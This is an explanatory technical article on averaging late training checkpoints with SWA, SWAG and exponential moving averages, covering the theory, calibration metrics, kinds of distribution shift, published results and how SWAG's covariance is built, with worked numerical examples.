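# Averaging late training checkpoints (SWA and SWAG) for robustness under distribution shift

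## What are late checkpoints, posteriors and distribution shift?

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) saves several copies of a neural network, called checkpoints, late in training and uses the mean of their weights as the final model, instead of keeping only the last copy. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for image classifiers. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) extended it to SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), which fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to the weights of the same checkpoints and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. A network in use often meets data unlike its training data, which is called distribution shift. A method that improved its accuracy on such data, or at least lowered its confidence in wrong predictions,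 would be useful if it took little extra compute.

### Why the weights keep moving

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ here. An image classifier takes an image x and returns a probability for each possible label y. The loss measures how badly the weights fit the training examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this in small steps. Each step draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient g (the direction in which the loss on that batch climbs fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

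θ ← θ − η g

The number η is the learning rate. Practitioners usually start with a large value and reduce it during training, so that the steps shrink and the weights stop changing.

With a constant learning rate, the weights never settle. For example, a model with one weight θ and two training examples might have losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 3)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 2, where the two gradients cancel. But if SGD draws one example at a time, each step follows only one of those gradients. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a step from 2 lands on either 1.9 or 2.1, and the next step moves the weight again.

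Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how wide this wandering is. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, with gradient noise of constant size and small enough steps, the weights settle into a Gaussian cloud around the minimum. For a single weight their result reduces to

variance of the cloud = η C / (2 S A)

where C is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, S the batch size and A the curvature of the loss. In the toy model C, S and A all equal 1, so the variance is about 0.05 and the weight typically sits some 0.2 away from the optimum. Doubling the learning rate doubles the variance, and doubling the batch size halves it. Where the loss is flat, the cloud spreads further.

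A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Late checkpoints are saved after the weights have stopped moving steadily towards a solution and begun to fluctuate around it. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, calls the period before this change transient and the period after it stationary. Checkpoints from the transient period can pull an average towards poor solutions.

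Late in training, SGD wanders inside a basin, a connected region of low training loss where one can average weights without the loss rising sharply. Izmailov and colleagues plotted slices of the loss for a trained network and found SGD moving around the edge of such a region without reaching its centre. They saw this with both a constant learning rate and a cyclical one, which repeatedly falls and then jumps back up.

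### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

A classifier with two weights, a and b, shows why the restriction to one basin matters. The classifier gives the label "apple" the probability σ(a·b·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose one training run ends at a = b = 2 and another at a = b = −2. For the input x = 1, both return σ(4), or 98.2%. They agree on every input because the minus signs cancel, so averaging their predictions changes nothing. Averaging their weights gives a = b = 0, a classifier that outputs 50% for every input. The two runs are in different basins, with a ridge of high loss between them.

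If the second run is instead a near neighbour of the first, with a = 2.2 and b = 1.5, it returns 96.4%. The mean of the two predictions is then 97.3%, while the mean weights, a = 2.1 and b = 1.75, give 97.5%. Averaging predictions and averaging weights are still different operations, but here their results are almost the same.

Izmailov and colleagues give the general reason. Write each checkpoint as the mean plus a deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so when one expands the network's output around the mean, the terms proportional to the deviations cancel, and only terms of the order of their squares remain. (The difference between two individual checkpoints has no such luck: it is of first order.)

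They also checked this with a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using models collected under a cyclical learning rate. Consecutive models assigned the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images. The weight-averaged network and the prediction-averaging ensemble agreed on 95.26%, although agreement on labels doesn't guarantee agreement on confidence. Averaging weights is attractive in practice because it requires only one network run for each new input, instead of k runs for an ensemble of k networks.

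### Posteriors

Why average predictions at all? The Bayesian answer starts from the fact that training data rarely pin down the weights. One begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and updates it on the training data D by Bayes' rule:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result is the posterior. Its highest point is the MAP ("maximum a posteriori") solution, which ordinary training with weight decay approximates. Weight decay steadily shrinks all weights towards zero. This corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, whose logarithm is, up to a constant, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

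A MAP solution bets everything on one setting. The Bayesian model average instead lets every setting predict and weights each prediction by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so in practice one draws J settings from the posterior, or from some stand-in for it, and takes the plain mean. This is the Monte Carlo estimate:

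p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/J) Σⱼ p(y|x,θⱼ)

Suppose only two settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that for a new photograph the first gives "apple" a probability of 90% and the second gives it 20%. The MAP solution is the first setting, so it gives 90%. The model average gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. On photographs where the two settings agree, averaging leaves the probability unchanged.

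In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue that neural networks are overconfident mainly because ordinary training keeps one explanation of the data and discards others that fit equally well. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different starting points. They regard it as an approximate Bayesian model average, and often a good one, because its members come from different basins and make different predictions. SWAG draws its networks from a single basin, whereas their MultiSWAG method fits a separate SWAG Gaussian to each of several training runs. SWA returns one set of weights rather than a model average, and that single network can at best approximate the averaged predictions of the networks around it.

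### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An example is a supermarket camera trained to tell apples from pears mostly on photographs taken in the morning, then used all day.

The shop starts opening late, and most photographs now come out dim. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the relation between input and label p(y|x) does not, so a dim photograph of a pear should still be labelled a pear. A new branch then sells its fruit in netting, which no training photograph showed. This is diversity shift, in which test inputs have features that were rare or absent in training. Finally, suppose apples always had green stickers and pears yellow ones, so the camera came to rely on the sticker. If the supplier then swaps the colours, the result is correlation shift, in which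 a feature that predicted the label stops doing so or predicts the opposite.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned diversity and correlation shift into quantities one can estimate. They set aside the features that determine the label, such as the fruit's shape, and look at the remaining features z, with density p(z) in training and q(z) in use:

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two datasets

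correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both

Each ranges from 0 to 1. If each sticker colour appears on half the fruit before and after a complete swap, the correlation shift is ½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 2) = 1, the maximum. The research dataset PACS, whose images come in several distinct styles, has high diversity shift. Colored MNIST has high correlation shift. Its handwritten digits are tinted so that colour predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time.

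The categories overlap. The swap changes the relation between the sticker and the label, but not between the whole photograph and the label, because the shape still determines the label. The same event therefore also counts as covariate shift. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) accordingly treats image noise, changes of domain and spurious correlations as covariate shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) instead treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and correlation shift as a separate category driven by a hidden variable.

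Real data can also contain both kinds of shift at once. To a person, ImageNet-V2 looks practically the same as ImageNet, the large photograph collection it imitates, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between them. They also found that most training methods designed for shifted data beat plain training on at most one of the two kinds. So a method's gain on new image styles is weak evidence that it also helps with misleading correlations.

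### Accuracy and confidence

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model's top label is right. Confidence is the probability the model gives to that top label. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average, over the test examples, of −ln of the probability the model gave to the true label. Suppose two fruit classifiers, A and B, choose the same labels for five photographs and get the last one wrong. If there are only two possible labels, a classifier that is 95% confident in the wrong label gives the true label a probability of 5%.

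| Photograph | Label right? | A: confidence | A: −ln p(truth) | B: confidence | B: −ln p(truth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 2 | yes | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 3 | yes | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 4 | yes | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.65 | 0.431 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 2.996 | 0.65 | 1.050 |
| Mean | 80% | 0.974 | 0.615 | 0.800 | 0.359 |

A and B are both 80% accurate, but B has a far lower (better) negative log-likelihood (NLL). Nearly all of A's NLL comes from one confident mistake.

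Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

With five equal bins, all of A's predictions fall between 0.8 and 1, so its ECE is |0.80 − 0.974| = 0.174. Three of B's predictions fall in that bin, with accuracy 1 and mean confidence 0.90. The other two fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with accuracy 0.5 and mean confidence 0.65. B's ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.10 + 2/5 × 0.15 = 0.12. B's confidence is better on both measures, although A and B give the same number of correct answers.

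With two bins instead of five, all of B's predictions fall in the upper bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE drops to zero. Five predictions are very few, but the problem doesn't disappear with more. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the binned estimate as biased, prone to overstating the error and dependent on the number of bins.

ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier work by Ferrer and Ramos. Roughly, this means a model can get a good ECE without giving good probabilities. If 60% of the fruit are apples, a camera that answers "apple, 60%" for every photograph has an ECE of about zero. NLL penalises that camera, because expected NLL is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities. But NLL mixes accuracy with calibration, so it's best to read it alongside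 ECE.

Neither measure shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) therefore drop the absolute value from ECE, so that a negative result means overconfidence, which is the usual error of networks on data far from their training set. This signed version gives −0.174 for A with five bins. It gives zero for B, because underconfidence in one bin offsets overconfidence in the other. Seligmann and colleagues are aware that errors can cancel this way and found that it rarely matters in practice, but they still report both versions.

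Accuracy and confidence can change separately in real networks too. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw output scores by one constant, chosen on held-out data. This changes the confidence but not the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling as a baseline for comparing models. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that, during part of training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on the same test data got worse.

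### Where the idea came from

Averaging the steps of a noisy optimiser is much older than deep learning. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992 studied the running mean of all the points the optimiser visits. As Lakshmanan recounts, under suitable conditions this mean achieves the lowest possible variance in the long run, even with fairly large steps. Their theory assumed well-behaved problems and a learning rate that decays to zero. In deep learning, averaging survived mostly as the exponential moving average (EMA), in which older weights count for less and less. In 2017 Mandt and colleagues used the noise to approximate the posterior, by tuning the learning rate and batch size of constant-rate SGD so that the cloud of weights it produces resembles the posterior. The 2018 SWA paper of Izmailov and colleagues averaged checkpoints with equal weight, using a learning rate high enough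 to keep them spread out, but kept only their mean. A year later Maddox and colleagues also kept the spread and used it as the width of an approximate posterior.

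## How is the average of late checkpoints made, and what does it gain on ordinary test data?

SWA changes only the last part of an ordinary training run. Izmailov and colleagues use the word "budget" for the number of epochs (full passes over the training data) after which ordinary SGD stops improving a given network. For most of their networks the procedure is:

1. Train normally for about 75% of the budget, then stop. These weights are the first entry in the average, w_SWA.
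2. Continue SGD from the same point with a constant or cyclical learning rate.
3. At the end of each epoch (constant rate) or each cycle (cyclical rate), add the current weights w to the running mean.
4. After the last epoch, pass the training data through the averaged network once to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics.

The update in step 3 is

w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of checkpoints already in the mean. If a weight is 2.0 at the start and 2.4 and 1.9 at the next two collections, the mean goes from 2.0 to 2.2 and then to 2.1. SGD itself never uses the mean and carries on from w. The extra cost is one weighted sum per epoch and one more copy of the weights, which Izmailov and colleagues put at around 10% more memory during training.

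In the cyclical version, the learning rate falls in a straight line from α₁ to α₂ over c steps and then jumps back:

α(i) = (1 − t) α₁ + t α₂, with t = (((i − 1) mod c) + 1) / c

SWA collects the weights when the learning rate reaches α₂ because SGD has just spent a while refining them. The individual checkpoints are therefore better than those from a constant learning rate, though a constant rate explores more of the basin.

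### Why batch normalisation needs an extra pass

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal to a standard mean and spread. During training, the layer calculates the signal's current mean and spread from each batch. After training, the network may receive a single photograph, so the layer uses estimates stored during training. Those estimates come from the networks that SGD visited, which did not include the averaged network.

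Suppose a signal is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the two inputs are independent and have variance 1. The signal's variance is then w₁² + w₂². Two checkpoints with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both give a variance of 2, but their mean, (1, 0), gives a variance of 1. A batch normalization layer that still divides by the checkpoints' stored standard deviation, √2, shrinks the signal to 71% of its intended size, so the next layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Averaging the stored standard deviation wouldn't help, because it is the same for both checkpoints. Running the training data through the averaged network and measuring the statistics again fixes the problem and requires no gradients.

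Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that their CIFAR-100 averages with the longest memory failed with the stored batch normalisation statistics but recovered fully once these were recomputed. Networks without batch normalisation, such as their VGG-16 and most transformers, don't need this step.

### When to start, how often to collect, how large the steps

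In the toy model with one weight, an optimum at 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, training starts at θ = 10. On average, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the optimum, so the starting error is practically gone after 100 steps. But the mean weight over the first 1,000 steps is still about 0.07 too high, more than double the random error of about 0.03 in such a mean. Leaving out the first 100 steps removes nearly all of the 0.07.

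With real networks, nobody knows exactly when this early phase ends. Izmailov and colleagues started averaging at 75% of the training budget for three architectures and at the full budget for two others. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) cites a re-examination of SWA by Guo and colleagues (a different paper from the one on calibration), which found that the benefit depends heavily on how far SGD had converged before averaging began.

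How often checkpoints are collected matters less than how long a stretch of training they cover. In the toy model, successive weights are nearly copies of each other, so the mean of 100 consecutive steps has a typical error of 0.095. With 100 checkpoints taken 50 steps apart, the error is 0.023, and using all 5,000 steps in that stretch only lowers it to 0.014. Morales-Brotons and colleagues likewise saw no difference between updating their average at every step and at every 16th. Many later users of SWA average every step, according to *Through the River* (2025), as does SWAD, a variant designed for new image domains.

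The learning rate is harder to choose. In a perfectly symmetrical bowl, it has almost no effect on the random error of a long average. Larger steps scatter the weights more widely, but they also make each checkpoint less dependent on the last, and the two effects cancel. Real loss surfaces are lopsided, however. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, give a simple example:

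f(x) = x²/2 + a (sin x − x), with 0 < a < 1

The minimum is at 0, but the bowl is flatter on the right, so SGD spends more time there and the centre of its cloud lies to the right of the minimum. Averaging finds the centre of the cloud, not the minimum. With a = 0.5 and the noise of the toy model, the gap works out at about 0.013 for a learning rate of 0.1 and roughly 0.06 for 0.4, and no amount of further averaging closes it. (A higher training loss need not mean a higher test error: SWA often has slightly worse training loss than SGD and better test accuracy, which Izmailov and colleagues attribute to its flatter position in the basin.)

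But if the learning rate is too low, the checkpoints barely differ and averaging them has little effect. Izmailov and colleagues tried constant rates from 0.001 to 0.1 on the 164-layer network. With higher rates, the average generally reached a good solution sooner, and the best rate was usually between the largest and smallest rates of the normal schedule. For Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers, the normal schedule falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and they ran SWA at 0.01.

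### Equal weights, fading weights and a sliding window

An EMA replaces the equal-weight mean with

θ_EMA ← β θ_EMA + (1 − β) θ

so a checkpoint's share shrinks by the factor β with every later update. In a symmetrical bowl, Hu and colleagues calculate how much of the variance of the individual weights remains in the EMA:

remaining share = (1 − β)(1 + βb) / ((1 + β)(1 − βb)), where b = 1 − ηA

With η the learning rate and A the curvature, b is 0.9 in the toy model. For β = 0.99, the share of noise that remains is about 9%, almost exactly that of an equal-weight mean of the last 200 steps, so the two methods can remove the same amount of noise. The EMA gradually drops the poor weights from early training, so nobody has to choose a starting point, but β limits how much noise it can remove. The noise in SWA keeps falling as checkpoints accumulate, but a bad early checkpoint stays in the mean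 permanently.

A sliding window takes the equal-weight mean of the latest L checkpoints. Kaddour introduced this method in 2022 as Latest Weight Averaging (LAWA). It has the drawback of storing L copies of the weights, so that the oldest can be dropped from the mean. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested LAWA on seven tasks and found that a window of about 1% of the training run usually reached a target score soonest. That is far shorter than the last quarter of training, which SWA averages. But their learning rate fell throughout, so older checkpoints were out of date, while SWA keeps the rate high and the weights keep moving around one region.

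### The original results

Izmailov and colleagues compared SWA with ordinary SGD on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. The table gives the mean test accuracy (%) over three runs.

| Network and data | SGD, 1 budget | SWA, 1 budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
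| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

For Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, about half of the 1.33-point gain comes without extra training, and the rest takes another 100 epochs. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of 6 to 12 networks, all collected within the standard training length, reached 82.27%. Averaging the weights nearly matched that accuracy with a single network, but only with the longer training.

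The ImageNet experiments started with pretrained networks from a public library and trained them for ten more epochs, with a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.00001 in each cycle. Accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94% for ResNet-152, and from 77.65% to 78.44% for DenseNet-161. These gains are harder to interpret because the baseline is the downloaded network without further training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the ten extra epochs.

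In another run, they trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 from scratch for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05 and averaged the weights from epoch 140 onwards. The individual checkpoints stayed at about 65% accuracy, but their average reached 81.7%, which shows that mediocre checkpoints can surround a good solution. Most of that 17-point gain is over weights that nobody would deploy. Ordinary SGD with a falling learning rate reached 80.82% in 200 epochs, so averaging beat a normally trained network by about one point and took 100 more epochs.

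### What an exponential average gains

Izmailov and colleagues had dismissed the EMA, because with a normal decaying schedule it did about as well as plain SGD. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that the timing was to blame. They trained networks with a rate that falls smoothly along a cosine curve and kept five EMAs with different memory lengths alongside. The average peaked well before the end of training, while the rate was still fairly high, and then got worse. For Wide ResNet-28-10 the best point came at around epoch 127 of 200. They chose the stopping epoch on a fifth of the training data, held out for that purpose, then retrained on all of it and measured test accuracy (%) over three runs:

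| Network and data | SGD | EMA | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.63 | 78.55 | 78.69 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 72.82 | 73.64 | 73.28 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.07 | 82.72 | 82.71 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.25 | 95.62 | 95.75 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 66.03 | 67.97 | 68.11 |

Neither kind of average is clearly better. The gains over SGD, 0.4 to 2 points, are similar to those of 2018, and this time the team used a proper validation set. When the team instead cut the learning rate in sudden steps, the EMA only matched SGD, as Izmailov and colleagues had reported.

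The gain was much larger when many of the training labels were wrong. CIFAR-100N contains the CIFAR-100 photographs with labels from human annotators, about 40% of them incorrect. On correctly labelled test images, a ResNet-34 trained with SGD reached 55.5% accuracy, and its EMA reached 65.15%. The EMA's accuracy peaked while the learning rate was high. As the rate fell, the network memorised the wrong labels, and the EMA dropped back to the level of SGD. The best specialised method for noisy labels, DivideMix, reached 71.13%, but it trains two networks at once and corrects labels during training.

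The calibration results are more mixed. For these, Morales-Brotons and colleagues stopped the EMA at the lowest validation loss, which comes earlier than the highest accuracy. On held-out CIFAR-100 data, the EMA lowered ECE from 20.57 to 8.12 percentage points for VGG-16, from 11.75 to 9.46 for ResNet-18, and only from 6.38 to 6.20 for Wide ResNet-28-10. After temperature scaling, Wide ResNet-28-10's ECE was 5.60 without the EMA and 3.37 with it, so averaging can still help after scaling. For ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, though, the scaled ECE was slightly worse with the EMA (3.57 against 3.35).

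With the full training set, the most accurate EMA of Wide ResNet-28-10 had higher accuracy and lower test loss than SGD (0.67 against 0.78), but it was less well calibrated as measured by raw ECE (6.78 against 4.88). Stopping earlier reduced the ECE to 5.03, still no better than SGD, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

They also tested whether the features a network learns are useful on another dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 52.77% with the SGD weights and 57.78% with the EMA weights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test robustness to distribution shift, because the new layer was trained on labelled images from the new dataset. Networks in use usually aren't retrained on labelled examples of the shifted data.

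### Against a well-tuned decay schedule

Lowering the learning rate also reduces the spread of the weights, so averaging may only duplicate the effect of a good schedule. Ajroldi and colleagues tested this on AlgoPerf, a training-method benchmark whose tasks include classifying ImageNet images with a vision transformer and reconstructing medical scans. They added LAWA or an EMA to NadamW, an optimiser with adaptive step sizes, using settings that had already performed well on the benchmark.

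With a falling learning rate, averaging reached the target scores in an average of 78% of the steps needed without it, and cut the estimated training time for the whole suite from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with LAWA and 540 with the EMA. Final scores improved only slightly. Averaging without a falling rate did worse than a falling rate alone on every task except the medical scans, where results varied a lot between runs. In a separate speech-recognition experiment, averaging helped substantially when the rate stayed high but hardly at all once it had fallen to zero.

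These results are less favourable to averaging than the constant-rate run of 2018, where the average beat a decaying schedule. The two studies used different networks and optimisers, and the 2018 average used 100 more epochs of training than its baseline. The later comparison covers more tasks and uses stronger baselines, so it deserves more weight in judging whether averaging can replace learning-rate decay.

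The order is partly reversed for image generation, where keeping an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights helped more than lowering the learning rate. Hu and colleagues trained a 675-million-parameter diffusion model on ImageNet. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise step by step. They scored the model by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. After 400,000 steps, a constant learning rate with an EMA scored 9.21. Lowering the rate over the last 40,000 steps without an EMA scored 9.49, and doing both scored 9.12. They tried starting the decay at five different points, and the combination beat the constant rate with an EMA at four of them.

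Schedule-Free had the best score, 9.05. This optimiser computes its gradients at a blend of the current weights and their running mean, so the average influences training, unlike in SWA or an ordinary EMA. The scores measure the quality of generated images, so they are weak evidence of how accurate or well calibrated a classifier would be.

*MAESTRO* (2025), which presents a model for satellite and aerial images, lowers the learning rate only to half its maximum during fine-tuning, so that the checkpoints stay different enough for the exponential moving average (EMA) to be useful. It updates the EMA once per epoch and sets the EMA's memory to roughly a fifth of the fine-tuning run.

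## How does SWAG turn the same checkpoints into a distribution over weights?

SWA keeps only the mean of the late checkpoints. During the same training run, SWAG also records how far each weight moved and which weights moved together, and it uses both to build a Gaussian around the SWA mean.

### The spread of each weight

SWAG needs a variance for every weight, and two running averages are enough to compute it. One is SWA's running mean of the weights, written θ̄ here. The other, q, is the mean of their squares, which Maddox and colleagues update in the same way:

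q ← (n q + θ²) / (n + 1)

Here θ is the current checkpoint, n is the number of weight settings already in the average, and the squares apply to each weight separately. Like θ̄, q starts from the weights at the beginning of the collection phase. At the end, θ̄ is the SWA mean, θ_SWA, and the variance of each weight is its mean square minus the square of its mean:

Σ_diag = diag(q − θ_SWA²)

The notation diag(…) places these variances on the diagonal of a matrix that is zero everywhere else. The subtraction can lose precision because 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. A weight near 1 with a true variance of 10⁻⁸ may therefore end up with a computed variance of zero or slightly below. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.swag*, from the open-source library TorchUncertainty, sets a minimum variance of 10⁻³⁰.

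A Gaussian with these variances alone, which Maddox and colleagues call SWAG-Diagonal, treats the weights as independent. But a change in one weight can often offset a change in another. For example, the output of the two-weight apple classifier σ(a·b·x) depends only on the product a·b. Moving from a = b = 2 to a = 2.2 and b = 1.82 barely changes the product, while raising both weights to 2.2 increases it from 4 to 4.84. The Gaussian needs covariances to make the first change more likely than the second. A covariance is positive when two weights tend to rise together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions.

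### Why SWAG doesn't store a full covariance matrix

A full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 10 million weights, that makes 10¹⁴ entries, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. But a covariance estimated from T checkpoints can describe spread in at most T directions, so T vectors can store the same information.

SWAG therefore stores vectors. After each update of the running mean, it computes the deviation D_i = θ_i − θ̄_i of the newest checkpoint and keeps the last K deviations as the columns of a matrix D̂. They define a second covariance:

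Σ_low-rank = D̂ D̂ᵀ / (K − 1)

The entry for two weights is the sum of the products of their deviations at each checkpoint, divided by K − 1. "Low-rank" means that the spread covers at most K directions out of millions. Sampling requires only D̂, so the full matrix never has to be written out.

SWAG measures deviations from the running mean because the final mean isn't available until training ends. The running mean already includes each new checkpoint, which shrinks that checkpoint's deviation by a factor of n/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier checkpoints. This hardly matters in a long run. Maddox and colleagues collected 140 checkpoints on CIFAR, and the deviations of the last 20 shrink by less than 1%. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by measuring deviations from the mean of the last checkpoints.

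With Σ_low-rank alone, every draw would lie in a thin slice of weight space with at most K dimensions. Adding Σ_diag gives every weight some spread of its own. SWAG's distribution is

N(θ_SWA, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank))

SWAG multiplies the sum of the two matrices by ½ because both contain the variance of each weight, so the plain sum would count it twice. Halving the sum makes the variances about right, but it also halves the covariances, which only Σ_low-rank contains. Two weights with a correlation of −1 across the checkpoints therefore have a correlation of about −0.5 in SWAG's distribution. Maddox and colleagues tried other factors with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and ½ worked best over several repetitions.

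### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, SWAG keeps K = 3 deviations, and the collection phase starts at (1.0, 2.0). SGD then passes through three checkpoints:

| Weights | Running mean | Running mean square | Stored deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 2.0), start | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.000, 4.000) | none |
| (1.2, 1.6) | (1.1, 1.8) | (1.220, 3.280) | (0.1, −0.2) |
| (0.8, 2.4) | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.027, 4.107) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
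| (1.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.020, 4.080) | (0, 0) |

The SWA mean is (1.0, 2.0). The diagonal variances are 1.02 − 1.0² = 0.02 and 4.08 − 2.0² = 0.08.

For the low-rank part, the squared deviations of the first weight add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and those of the second to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. The products of the two are −0.02 and −0.08, which makes −0.10. Dividing by K − 1 = 2 gives

Σ_low-rank = [[0.025, −0.05], [−0.05, 0.10]]

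and the final covariance is

½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank) = [[0.0225, −0.025], [−0.025, 0.09]]

The standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.30, so the correlation is −0.025 / (0.15 × 0.30) = −0.56. In the checkpoints themselves the correlation is −1: whenever the first weight rises by 0.2, the second falls by 0.4. The diagonal term has blurred this line into an ellipse. (The result isn't exactly −0.5 because, with so few checkpoints, the two estimates of the variances differ a little.)

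The Gaussian keeps some of the correlation between the two weights. Its density is about 17 times as high at (1.2, 1.6), which SGD visited, as at (1.2, 2.4), where both weights are high. With Σ_diag alone, the two points would have the same density.

### Drawing networks and averaging their predictions

To draw a network, SWAG adds two kinds of noise to the mean:

θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D̂ z₂

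The entries of z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The vector z₁ has one entry for each weight, and z₂ has one for each stored deviation, so the z₂ term moves all weights together along directions that SGD took.

In the example, the z₁ term multiplies its random numbers by 0.1 and 0.2. The z₂ term multiplies each deviation by its random number, adds the results and halves the sum. If z₁ = (0.5, 1) and z₂ = (1, −1, 0.3), the first noise is (0.05, 0.2) and the second is ½ × (0.3, −0.6) = (0.15, −0.3). The drawn network has weights (1.20, 1.90). Without the first noise, its weights would be (1.15, 1.70), which is on the line through the checkpoints.

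A prediction then takes four steps:

1. Draw a weight setting θ̃.
2. Pass training data through it to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics.
3. Run the new input through it and record the probability of each label.
4. Repeat for about 30 draws and average the probabilities.

Averaging the weights of the 30 draws would be pointless because it would roughly recover the SWA mean. Step 2 is necessary for the same reason as in SWA, and skipping it made the NLL clearly worse for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues saved time by using a random tenth of the training images for this step. Jordahn and colleagues avoided the need for it in their image networks by replacing batch normalisation with a different kind of layer.

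On the Wide ResNet, SWAG needed about three draws to match SWA's NLL and about 30 for its accuracy to stabilize. TorchUncertainty uses 16 by default.

### Costs and settings

SWAG stores the mean, the mean square and K deviations, for a total of K + 2 vectors, each the size of the network's weights. Maddox and colleagues use K = 20. For the network with 10 million weights, the 22 vectors take up 0.88 gigabytes, while the network itself takes up 0.04. They can be kept in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics card, and updating them once per epoch adds almost nothing to the training time.

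Storage is a bigger problem for larger networks. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares SWAG with its own low-rank method on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. SWAG stored 208 million numbers, while the low-rank method stored 1.5 million. SWAG's accuracy was competitive, but its NLL was worse. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reduces storage by applying SWAG only to small modules within a network.

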